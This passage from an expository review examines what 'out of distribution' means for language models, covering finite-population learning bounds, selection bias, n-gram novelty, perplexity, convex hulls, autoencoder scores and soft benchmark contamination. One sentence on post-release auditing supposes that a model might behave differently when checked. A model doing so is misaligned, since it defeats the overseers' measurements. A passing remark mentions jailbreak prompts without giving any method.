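The assumption that web text comes from a fixed distribution probably does more harm for some subjects than for others. English word order hardly changes from one year to the next, so a model of it from 2024 should still work in 2026. Office-holders and medical guidelines do change, so for text about them "the distribution of English text" needs a date, just as the distribution of incomes does.

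### Learning from a finite population

Höltgen and Williamson propose replacing the data-generating distribution with a finite population, a definite collection of items from which the training set is selected. They show that a standard result of learning theory still holds almost unchanged.

Imagine an urn with l + k labelled items, each belonging to one of two classes. Someone takes out l items for training without putting any back, and k remain. For a classifier f, let v(f) be its error rate on the l training items and u′(f) its error rate on the k remaining ones. The theorem limits the share of all possible training sets of size l for which these two rates differ by more than ε for at least one classifier under consideration:

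share of draws with |u′(f) − v(f)| > ε for some f < 9 · ((2l)ʰ / h!) · exp(−ε²l/4)

The formula applies when k ≥ l > 2/ε. The VC dimension, h, measures how flexible the classifiers are. It is the largest number of items they can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points on a sheet of paper into two classes, h is 3, because lines can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four.

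For example, a classifier that adds up nine weighted measurements of a review and compares the total with a cut-off has h = 10. With 200,000 training reviews, fewer than one draw in 7,000 gives a gap of more than five percentage points. With 100,000 reviews, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the formula gives no useful limit. A bound of this kind is much weaker for large neural networks, which are far more flexible.

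The theorem only counts training sets and doesn't involve probabilities. To conclude that the gap is small for the training set we have, we need a reason to believe that it isn't one of the few with a large gap. Random selection would be such a reason, but crawlers and filters do not select at random. The theorem also covers only items that were in the urn, so it doesn't cover a page that someone writes next year. If we define the population to include future pages, the selection is certainly not random, because no future page could have entered the training set.

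Theorists already treat training text both as samples from a distribution and as a fixed, finite dataset. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treats whole documents as samples from a data-generating process. Developers often train on shorter chunks, which are not independent samples from that process when several come from one document. For chunks, the paper reinterprets its guarantee as applying to random draws from a fixed, finite dataset. It points out that independence depends on how we draw from a set, not on what the set contains. We could draw independently from a collection of almost identical documents, and the guarantee would hold for that collection but would not apply to other text.

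### How selection distorts an average

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error in an average, which we can use to examine how much difference non-random selection makes. The paper is about surveys, but the formula applies to any selection from a finite population.

Take a population of N documents, of which l are in the corpus. For each document j, let eⱼ be 1 if a given model makes a mistake on it, for instance by misjudging its topic, and 0 if not. Let Rⱼ be 1 if the document is in the corpus and 0 if it is not. Then

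mean error in the corpus − mean error in the population = ρ · √((N − l)/l) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the population, and ρ is the correlation between R and e, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. If ρ is positive, the corpus overrepresents documents on which the model fails, so the model looks worse on the corpus than it is across the population, and if ρ is negative, it looks better.

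The derivation assumes nothing about how the documents were chosen. The mean error in the corpus is the population average of R · e divided by the population average of R, which is l/N. Subtracting the mean error in the population leaves the covariance of R and e, divided by l/N. That covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √((l/N)(1 − l/N)). Dividing that standard deviation by l/N gives the square root in the formula.

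Suppose the population has N = 10¹² documents, the corpus has l = 10¹⁰, and σ is 0.5, as it is when the model is wrong half the time. The square root is √99, or about 9.95. If ρ is 0.005, the gap is

0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. If the choice of documents had been random and the model fixed beforehand, the average of ρ² would be 1/(N − 1), so ρ would typically be around 10⁻⁶ in size. The gap would then be about 0.0005 points.

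A correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng estimated one of −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, were as informative about Trump's share as a random sample of about 400. The corpus in the example is also 1% of its population, so its ten billion documents are as informative about the model's average error as about 404 random documents. A researcher who treated the corpus as a random sample would calculate a standard error of 0.0005 points, but the real gap would be 5,000 times as large. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data makes researchers more confident in a wrong estimate.

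Quality filters probably produce larger correlations, because they select for properties that affect how hard a text is. The Olmo team kept less than 4% of the documents in its crawl, which makes the square root about 5. If, to take invented figures, a model's error rate were 45% on the kept documents and 50% across the crawl, ρ would be only about −0.02, but the corpus would estimate the error on the crawl about as accurately as 100 random documents. Selection also begins before filtering, because a crawler cannot collect text that platforms keep private.

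The crawl may be the wrong population to compare the corpus with, because it includes spam, which filters are meant to remove and nobody needs a model to predict well. Developers care more about the questions that users will ask. But the formula applies only if the corpus is part of the population, and old web pages are not part of a set of future questions.

ρ also cannot be calculated from the corpus alone, because R is 1 for every document in it. Meng could calculate it for Trump voters only after the election, when the true vote was known. Developers who keep the documents their filters reject can do something similar by testing the model on a random sample of them, but they cannot do this for text that no crawler reached. ρ also varies with the quantity being estimated. Selection might have almost no effect on an estimate of how often a model makes grammatical mistakes and a large effect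 on an estimate of how well it understands slang.

If the model was trained on the corpus, ρ includes the effects of both selection and training, because models tend to make fewer mistakes on documents they were trained on. To separate the two effects, researchers need documents that passed the same filters but were not used for training.

### In defence of the distribution

Defenders of the data-generating distribution can agree with much of this and still keep P as an idealisation. Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, notes that some statisticians believe there are no probability samples in real life, because even a carefully designed survey suffers from refusals and faulty contact lists. Statisticians still use the theory of random sampling as an approximation.

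Meng distinguishes three kinds of probability. Design probability comes from randomisation someone carried out, such as drawing lots or, for a developer, sampling documents by weight. "Divine" probability belongs to a mechanism that we imagine nature or God to have used, and a true distribution of web text would be of this kind. Device probability is a modelling tool, which can be useful without being true. Treating P as a device avoids the question of whether it exists, but someone then has to show that it works for the purpose at hand.

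No test on a corpus and a new sentence can establish that both came from the same distribution P, because we can always write down a distribution that could have produced the corpus and that gives the sentence almost any probability we like. The need for an inductive bias, which the chilli-pepper reviews illustrated, remains even if both did come from the same source.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, examine how far this kind of scepticism goes. In their example, someone predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every prediction method gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in another three, and no days right in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time, so no method seems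 better than guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They defend a more modest justification, in which the user of a standard learning method supplies a model, meaning a set of candidate rules, and theory can show that the method does well relative to that set. This helps the defenders of P, because a method can be justified without a general guarantee that the world suits it. It also supports Höltgen and Williamson's demand that developers justify their modelling choices openly. Assuming a finite population does not solve the problem, because knowing that unseen documents belong to the same collection does not tell us what they contain.

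Another defence replaces i.i.d. sampling with a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every order of the items is equally probable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since a card that has been dealt cannot be dealt again. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if it were i.i.d. from some unknown distribution, so we can calculate with P without believing that it is real. Exchangeability is also useful for finite sequences. If 99 old documents and one new one are exchangeable, a model fixed beforehand has a 1% chance of doing worst on the new one, ignoring ties.

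Exchangeability holds by construction between random parts of a shuffled corpus, but it fails between old and new web pages, because a page from 2019 cannot report the events of 2026. Exchangeability therefore supports ordinary held-out tests, but not the assumption that results on a corpus will carry over to later use.

A third reply is that every corpus has a distribution in any case. Meng observes that any finite population has its own histogram, which gives probabilities without any reference to randomness. For a corpus of l documents, this empirical distribution is

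P̂(x) = (number of times document x occurs in the corpus) / l

The empirical distribution of a corpus exists, and if the corpus is public, anyone with enough computing power can calculate it. But only documents in the corpus have nonzero probability, so every new document has probability zero, whether it is a sensible question about a glass object or a page of random letters. To separate the two, we still have to decide which texts count as similar.

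### Outside which population?

If the sceptics are right, "out of distribution" has to mean outside a stated population. The fnurzle question is then outside some populations and inside others, depending on how we group inputs, and we can say this without assuming that web text has a true distribution.

Researchers often don't state which population they mean. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses "out of distribution" for typos given to a model trained on stories without them, but also for changes of language style and for jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's safety training. The typos can be compared with a definite collection, the training stories, but jailbreak prompts for a large web-trained model have no equally clear comparison. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes the boundary between in and out of distribution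 as "ill-defined" for models with such broad training data, because their categories are open-ended. It treats whether an input is out of distribution as depending on what a particular model learned.

Much of the earlier arithmetic still works without a true P. For example, predicting the review classifier's score on a new mixture takes only counts of reviews and the classifier's accuracy on each kind. Scores measured on a definite test set also remain valid. But a general claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" becomes much harder to justify. To estimate performance on out-of-distribution inputs in general, a researcher would need a population of all such inputs and a random sample from it. Boglioni and colleagues found that a single outside test set is no substitute for such a sample.

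A developer can still obtain a guarantee about a model's error rate in real use by drawing the sample after release. If the developer picks 10,000 of a month's requests at random and checks the answers, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error rate in the sample is likely to be from the rate for the whole month. The guarantee relies only on the random draw from a finite set of requests, so the requests don't have to resemble the training data. People must be able to judge the answers, and the model must behave the same way whether or not anyone checks. The method also measures only the average error, so it could easily miss a rare disaster.

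The result applies only to that month's requests. Zhao points out that users adapt their prompts in response to a language model's answers, and that automated evaluators shape the data for later training. Zhao therefore compares the task to monitoring a system that keeps changing. The developer would have to draw a new sample each time the requests or the model changed.

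## New strings, improbable text and unfamiliar representations

After choosing a population, such as the documents in a public corpus, a researcher still needs a way to measure how far an input lies from it to decide whether that input is out of distribution. The measure could be whether the exact words occur in the corpus, how probable the text is, where it falls in a geometric space, or how the model processes it internally. These measures often give different results for the same input.

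### Exact strings

The simplest test is whether the corpus contains the input word for word, but almost nothing longer than a sentence passes it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains at most 10¹³ of these strings, because each must start at a different position.

Most of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish that nobody would type, so this count exaggerates the problem. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) estimated how many strings are plausible. They assumed that for 90% of tokens, the preceding text leaves at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, which is like choosing among 3.5 equally likely tokens. The number of plausible strings then roughly triples with each token. After 30 tokens it is about 4 × 10¹⁴, over a thousand times the 334 billion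 tokens in the Pile, the public corpus they studied. They concluded that almost all strings of 23 or more tokens should be new unless someone has copied them. The fnurzle question is longer than that, and so are most emails, so we learn little by calling them new strings.

The exact-string test is more informative about a model's output, because it can reveal copying. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and n-gram novelty is the share of n-grams in a text that do not occur in the training data. For example, suppose each letter is a token, the training data consist of "hello" and "world", and the model writes "lloyd". One of the five letters is new (y), as are two of the four pairs (oy and yd) and two of the three triples (loy and oyd).

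Merrill and colleagues measured the novelty of text generated by Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile. They compared it with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile's cutoff date.

| Length of n-gram | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model copied long runs more often than people did. Many of these were pieces of software licences and standard code, including a 64-token run that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The choice of human text also mattered. The Pile's validation set is supposed to be separate from the training data, but 25% of the validation documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

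Novelty scores also depend on how the model selects tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable ones. At temperature 0, where it always selects the most probable token, the share of new 10-grams fell from 93% to 69%. The model was the same in both cases, so n-gram novelty can't be a direct measure of its ability to generalise.

A high novelty score can also be a bad sign. In an early study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) pointed out that random nonsense would be highly novel. They found that GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words, but also that 74% of the sentences from another model had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked expert writers to judge expressions in human and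 AI text. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. N-gram novelty also misses copying when the model has changed the wording.

### Improbable text

A second approach is to call an input out of distribution if it is improbable. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so the support of its distribution includes every string anyone can type. Researchers therefore can't use the support as the boundary and have to choose a probability threshold.

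To keep a text's length from deciding the result, researchers usually average over its tokens. For a text of T tokens, the perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. High perplexity therefore means improbable text. The table below gives the perplexity of four inputs, calculated from invented but plausible token probabilities.

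| Input | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One word repeated 1,700 times | 0.001 for the first 20 tokens, 0.99 for the rest | 1.1 |
| An ordinary sentence of 20 tokens | 0.1 for each token | 10 |
| The same sentence with a typo | 0.0001 for one token, 0.1 for the rest | 14 |
| A 20-token sentence on a rare subject | 0.001 for five technical terms, 0.1 for the rest | 32 |

A perplexity threshold of 20 would flag only the sentence on a rare subject, which may be clear and correct. It would miss the typo and the repeated word, which has the lowest perplexity of the four because each repetition is easy to predict after the first few. A rule that also flagged unusually low perplexity could catch the repeated word, but it would flag software licences and famous quotations too.

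Perplexity has similar weaknesses on real data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift in classification tasks. A background shift changes features that don't affect the correct label, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, which belongs to none of the categories it has learned.

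The researchers compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets, each with one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution dataset. One detector was GPT-2's perplexity after further training on the in-distribution texts. The other was a classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the label it ranked highest. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random out-of-distribution text as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

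Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. When the in-distribution data were short film reviews, for example, it scored 98.7% at detecting Yelp business reviews, while classifier confidence scored 57.5%. Confidence did better on both semantic shifts. On news stories from unfamiliar categories, it scored 78.9%, against 60.2% for perplexity. This makes sense because perplexity depends on every word, whereas a classifier's confidence depends mainly on the words that matter for the label.

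Neither detector worked well on most of a further set of deliberately difficult examples. For texts with added spelling errors, perplexity scored 43.9%, slightly worse than guessing. For texts with "and true is true" added five times, it scored 19.6%, so it usually rated the repetitive text as more normal than the real one. The differences were easy to detect with training, since a simple classifier trained on examples of both kinds could tell them apart almost perfectly.

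Detecting a shift also doesn't reliably predict mistakes. The classifier trained on short film reviews got 94.4% of the Yelp reviews right, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews, although perplexity separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly. A natural language inference classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on another dataset, although perplexity detected that shift slightly less well.

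### Improbable answers

A model's accuracy can depend on the probability of the correct answer as well as that of the input, even in tasks where the answer's probability should make no difference. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. However, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was improbable. Both kinds of message look like random letters before decoding, so a measure of the input alone could easily miss the difference.

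The study covered five models and 11 tasks, and found similar effects in other cases. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. Performance also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare version. The probability of the input usually had a smaller effect than the probability of the output.

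The researchers attribute these effects to training on next-word prediction. A model that can't reliably decode a word will tend to choose one that fits the sentence, which raises accuracy on probable messages and lowers it on improbable ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT-4 sometimes answered with a well-known saying instead of the hidden message.

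A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The frequency of the task mattered less than it had for earlier models. o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and from the second letters, a much rarer task, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. It was less accurate, however, on the rare versions of some harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

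These models are now old, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current ones can do. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of the tasks were harder than others, not that models were incapable of them. Their method is still useful because it compares questions that require the same procedure but differ in probability. It also shows that difficulty can differ even when accuracy is the same.

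Rarity doesn't affect every ability equally, so a single probability threshold can't capture its effects. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one as the words become rarer. Averaged over seven models, accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. On sentences about causing something to happen, it rose from 73.8% to 84.2% with rare words, then fell to 74.1% with the rarest.

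### Inside or outside the data

Some researchers describe the problem geometrically, saying that models interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. The distinction is clear when each example has a single measurement. If a model has learned from houses of 50 to 200 square metres, a house of 120 square metres requires interpolation and one of 500 requires extrapolation.

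For data with many measurements, a common definition uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points:

hull = {λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ add up to 1}

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting for a new point counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

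Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with this definition, almost everything a modern model does is extrapolation. They cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull of n earlier ones approaches 1 if n is above

2^(d/2) / d

and 0 if n is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 10¹³ points. For d = 4,096, the number of values that the model Llama 3.1 8B uses to represent a token, it would be about 10⁶¹³. Real representations do not fill a ball evenly, but no conceivable dataset comes near that number.

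High-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface. In 100 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 5% leaves only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its volume. Most random points are therefore near the edge, and a new point is likely to lie beyond the others in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise concludes that generalising requires extrapolation even when the new data come from the training distribution.

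Balestriero and colleagues tested this on real images, representing each one by a random selection of a trained network's internal values. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images when 10 values were used, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. These were ordinary held-out images, which networks classify well. An input can therefore be outside the hull without being out of distribution, and being outside it is not a good sign that a model will fail.

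Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that this result depends on the choice of space. Suppose three points lie on a circle at angles of 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The middle point lies between the other two if we describe them by angle, but if we describe them by their position on the page, it lies off the straight line that joins the others, because the circle is curved.

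Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the 128 internal values for each image into a few numbers and reconstructed them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating for those images.

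Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can mislead. They used eight standard methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies inside the hull of the others, but none of the methods preserved this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed space is better justified, because the classifier still works when it receives the reconstructed values. But a few numbers that are enough to identify a digit may omit a difference that matters for another task, and a language model has no single task that determines which differences to keep.

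*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) argues that language models can't generate valid scientific data for tasks outside the hull of their training data. It places the standard form of Ohm's law inside the hull because textbooks cover it widely, and an unusual short-circuit experiment outside it. This argument is about how often the training data cover a subject. The hull adds nothing to it unless the space is stated, and in a high-dimensional space ordinary new sentences would probably be outside the hull too.

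### Distance to the nearest example

Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance from the training data predicted accuracy better than whether an image was inside the hull. The closer a test image was to training images, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly. A point can be inside the hull but far from every example, or just outside it and very close to one.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, applied the idea of distance to the output of language models. They used an embedding φ, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output y is its distance from the closest document d in the corpus:

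novelty(y) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all documents d

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so an exact copy has a novelty of zero. The researchers first searched for likely matches, then compared shorter passages using a more precise model. They divided each similarity score by the typical score for new human text of the same length, because raw scores varied with length and subject.

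The researchers tested the SmolLM models, whose pretraining data are public. When the first version of SmolLM continued a human text, its output was about as close to the training data as new human writing was. Its output was closer to the training data when it wrote without a prompt. They also found signs of reuse over longer passages than n-gram counts had shown. For benchmark questions, they counted only correct answers, since nonsense is far from everything in the corpus and would otherwise appear very novel.

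Distance avoids the problem with hulls in high dimensions, but it still depends on the embedding φ. Two arithmetic problems that differ only in a number may have almost identical embeddings but different answers. The distance would then be small even if the model needed a calculation absent from its training data.

### Measurements from inside the model

Instead of choosing a space from outside, researchers can measure how a model processes an input. *At the Edge of Understanding* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal values into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If x is the list of internal values for one token, the autoencoder calculates

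z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

W, b and D contain numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list z records how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use little feature activity.

The researchers expected an unfamiliar input to activate more features, to have a poorer reconstruction, or both. They combined the two signs in an "energy score":

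F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first part is the reconstruction error divided by its usual size, s. In the second part, pᵢ is how often feature i was active on the autoencoder's training data. Rare features raise the score most, because a feature that was active 1% of the time has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, while one that was active half the time has a weight of zero.

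They tested the score on a small model trained only on TinyStories, so typos were definitely new to it. When every word had a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. With typos in half the words, the average energy was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same text without typos.

These averages show that the score responds to a known shift, but it is less reliable for single texts. Many texts with typos in 20% of their words scored in the same range as clean stories. For the same texts, the energy score was almost uncorrelated with two established measures, entropy and Mahalanobis distance. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average of the data, allowing for how much the data vary in each direction. The three scores would therefore rate largely different texts as the most unusual.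 However, training on texts that the energy score rated as unusual helped the model cope with typos more than training on texts chosen by the other two measures.

The results for larger models are harder to interpret. Typos in 5% of the words in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, lowered the score of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.26% to 86.45%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.01% and also activated more features. But web text contains many typos, so typos were almost certainly not new to either model. A typo can also remove information, for example by changing a name that the question depends on. The autoencoder for Llama was trained on chatbot conversations, not on Llama's pretraining data, so "rare" meant rare in those conversations.

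### Shift relative to a learner

The TinyStories experiment measures novelty through one particular model. Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, give a formal definition of shift that also depends on the learner. They measure the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

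d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all events a

If S is the training distribution and T the test distribution, the ordinary extent of the shift is d(S, T), which is the same for every learner. For the version that depends on the learner, let P* be the closest that any model available to the learner can come to S. The shift is then

shift for the learner = d(P*, T) − d(P*, S)

It measures how much worse the learner's best model of the training data fits the test data.

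Suppose that 90% of reviews are short in training but only 50% are short in testing, and that the learner only has to predict these proportions. The ordinary shift is 0.4. A flexible learner can match the training data exactly, so d(P*, S) is 0, d(P*, T) is 0.4 and its shift is 0.4. A crude learner might have models that can't represent more than 60% short reviews. Its best model of the training data predicts 60%, which is 0.3 away from the training data and 0.1 away from the test data, so its shift is −0.2. The shift is negative because the test data are closer than the training data to what this learner can represent.

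The definition formalises the earlier point about inductive bias, since a suitable bias can make a shift harmless or even helpful. It doesn't provide a practical test, because S and T are normally unknown, so the distances can't be calculated. Like the standard definition, it can't be used to classify a single prompt, and it assumes that true distributions exist, which Höltgen and Williamson reject.

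### Can a model provide evidence of its own novelty?

Measures that depend on the model risk circular reasoning. If a researcher calls an input out of distribution whenever the model has difficulty processing it, the claim that models do badly out of distribution becomes partly true by definition. A model that handled completely new material well might also process it without difficulty, so the researcher would count the material as in-distribution and miss a real case of generalisation. Ordinary questions about a common subject could also look new if the model had learned that subject poorly.

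A measure taken from the model can still be evidence of novelty if researchers first test it on cases where they know the training data. The typos in TinyStories are such a case, but they do not show whether the energy score responds to new material or to anything awkward to process. Researchers could check by training two models on stories that differ only in whether they contain typos. If typos raised the score much more in the model that had never seen them, the score would reflect what was in the training data. If they raised it equally in both, it would mainly reflect how hard typos are to process.

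Even a good result would apply only to small models and typos. Researchers who used the score on a web-trained model would have to assume that it works the same way there. To check that assumption for a particular kind of text, they would need to know whether the training data contain that kind of text.

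## Test questions that appear in the training data in other words

Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data because a model that has seen a question before may answer it from memory. Researchers call test material in the training data "contamination", and developers usually look for it by searching for strings that the test and the training data share. But a training example can teach a model to solve a test question even if the two have no sentence in common.

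MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, includes a task to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3]]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a function in Olmo 3's midtraining data that does the same thing. MBPP's solution keeps a stack of items still to unpack, while the function in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The two also differ in their names and comments, but a model that learned to write the training function could solve the MBPP problem.

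The training example is a semantic duplicate of the test item, meaning that it has the same content in different words, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A function that reverses a list is on the same topic as the flattening task but isn't a duplicate, because reversing a list doesn't require unpacking the lists inside it. Spiesberger and colleagues call contamination by semantic duplicates "soft contamination".

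The researchers apply the definition generously. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string. They pair it with a training example about finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, but a solver still has to think of that step.

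The researchers classified 2,350 duplicate pairs from MBPP and from CodeForces, a set of harder problems from programming competitions. In 42.9% of the MBPP pairs and 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems were stated differently but had the same algorithm. Only 19.3% and 9.9% were rewordings in the same language. Many semantic duplicates are therefore more like a worked example in a textbook than a leaked exam paper. They matter much more if a high score is meant to show that a model can devise an algorithm than if it is only meant to show that the model can program.

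### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The researchers searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all the post-training data for its Instruct version, about 260 gigabytes of text. They embedded each text and benchmark question, then measured the cosine similarity between every question and every text. For each question and each of five datasets, they took 100 texts from the most similar 0.1%, either the 100 closest or a random sample. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each pair was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs Flash had marked as duplicates.

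The judging was necessary because texts with similar embeddings often contain different problems. Even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

All the MBPP problems and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their closest matches. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training example was more general than the test problem, it missed 16.5% of the MBPP duplicates and 30.4% of the CodeForces ones. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported and the search left out most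 of the pretraining data.

The claim that a problem has *at least one* duplicate is sensitive to false alarms, however. If the judge wrongly accepted 5.5% of pairs and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 pairs would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%

The second check should have removed many of these errors. About 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate when the researchers looked only at the closest match in each of the five datasets, and false alarms alone would produce that result for only about 25%. Most MBPP problems therefore almost certainly have duplicates in the data, even if "every" is slightly too strong. The CodeForces figure is less likely to be inflated by false alarms, because the judge marked none of the hand-labelled pairs that were unrelated or merely shared a technique as duplicates.

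The search also found word-for-word copies of test questions. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which a solver uses clues to fill in a grid showing, for example, who lives in which house. At least 49.5% of the puzzles, including about 70% of the larger ones, were in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic score and has since corrected the error.

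During reinforcement learning, that score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase, but this stage also trained the model on other reasoning problems. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates in the training data.

### What string filters miss

A typical decontamination filter removes a training document if it shares a long enough run of words or tokens with a test question. Published methods usually require a run of between 10 and 20. The instruction in the flattening task has ten words, so no document can share a run of 13 words with it.

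Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the semantic duplicates they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's method (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's method (shared runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

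The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters because the Olmo team had already decontaminated some of this data, which may have removed the duplicates that were easy to catch. Even so, changing the length of the run of text that must match would not help much when two problems share only an algorithm.

Developers can check a small collection for texts that match test questions in meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about 5 million possible pairs, using string matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 350 million texts, so the 468 CodeForces problems alone gave over 160 billion pairs. Computers can compare embeddings at that scale, but no judge can read all the pairs, and the embedding comparison will miss a duplicate with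 an unusual embedding.

### Training on half a benchmark

To test whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the "seen" questions), with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves.

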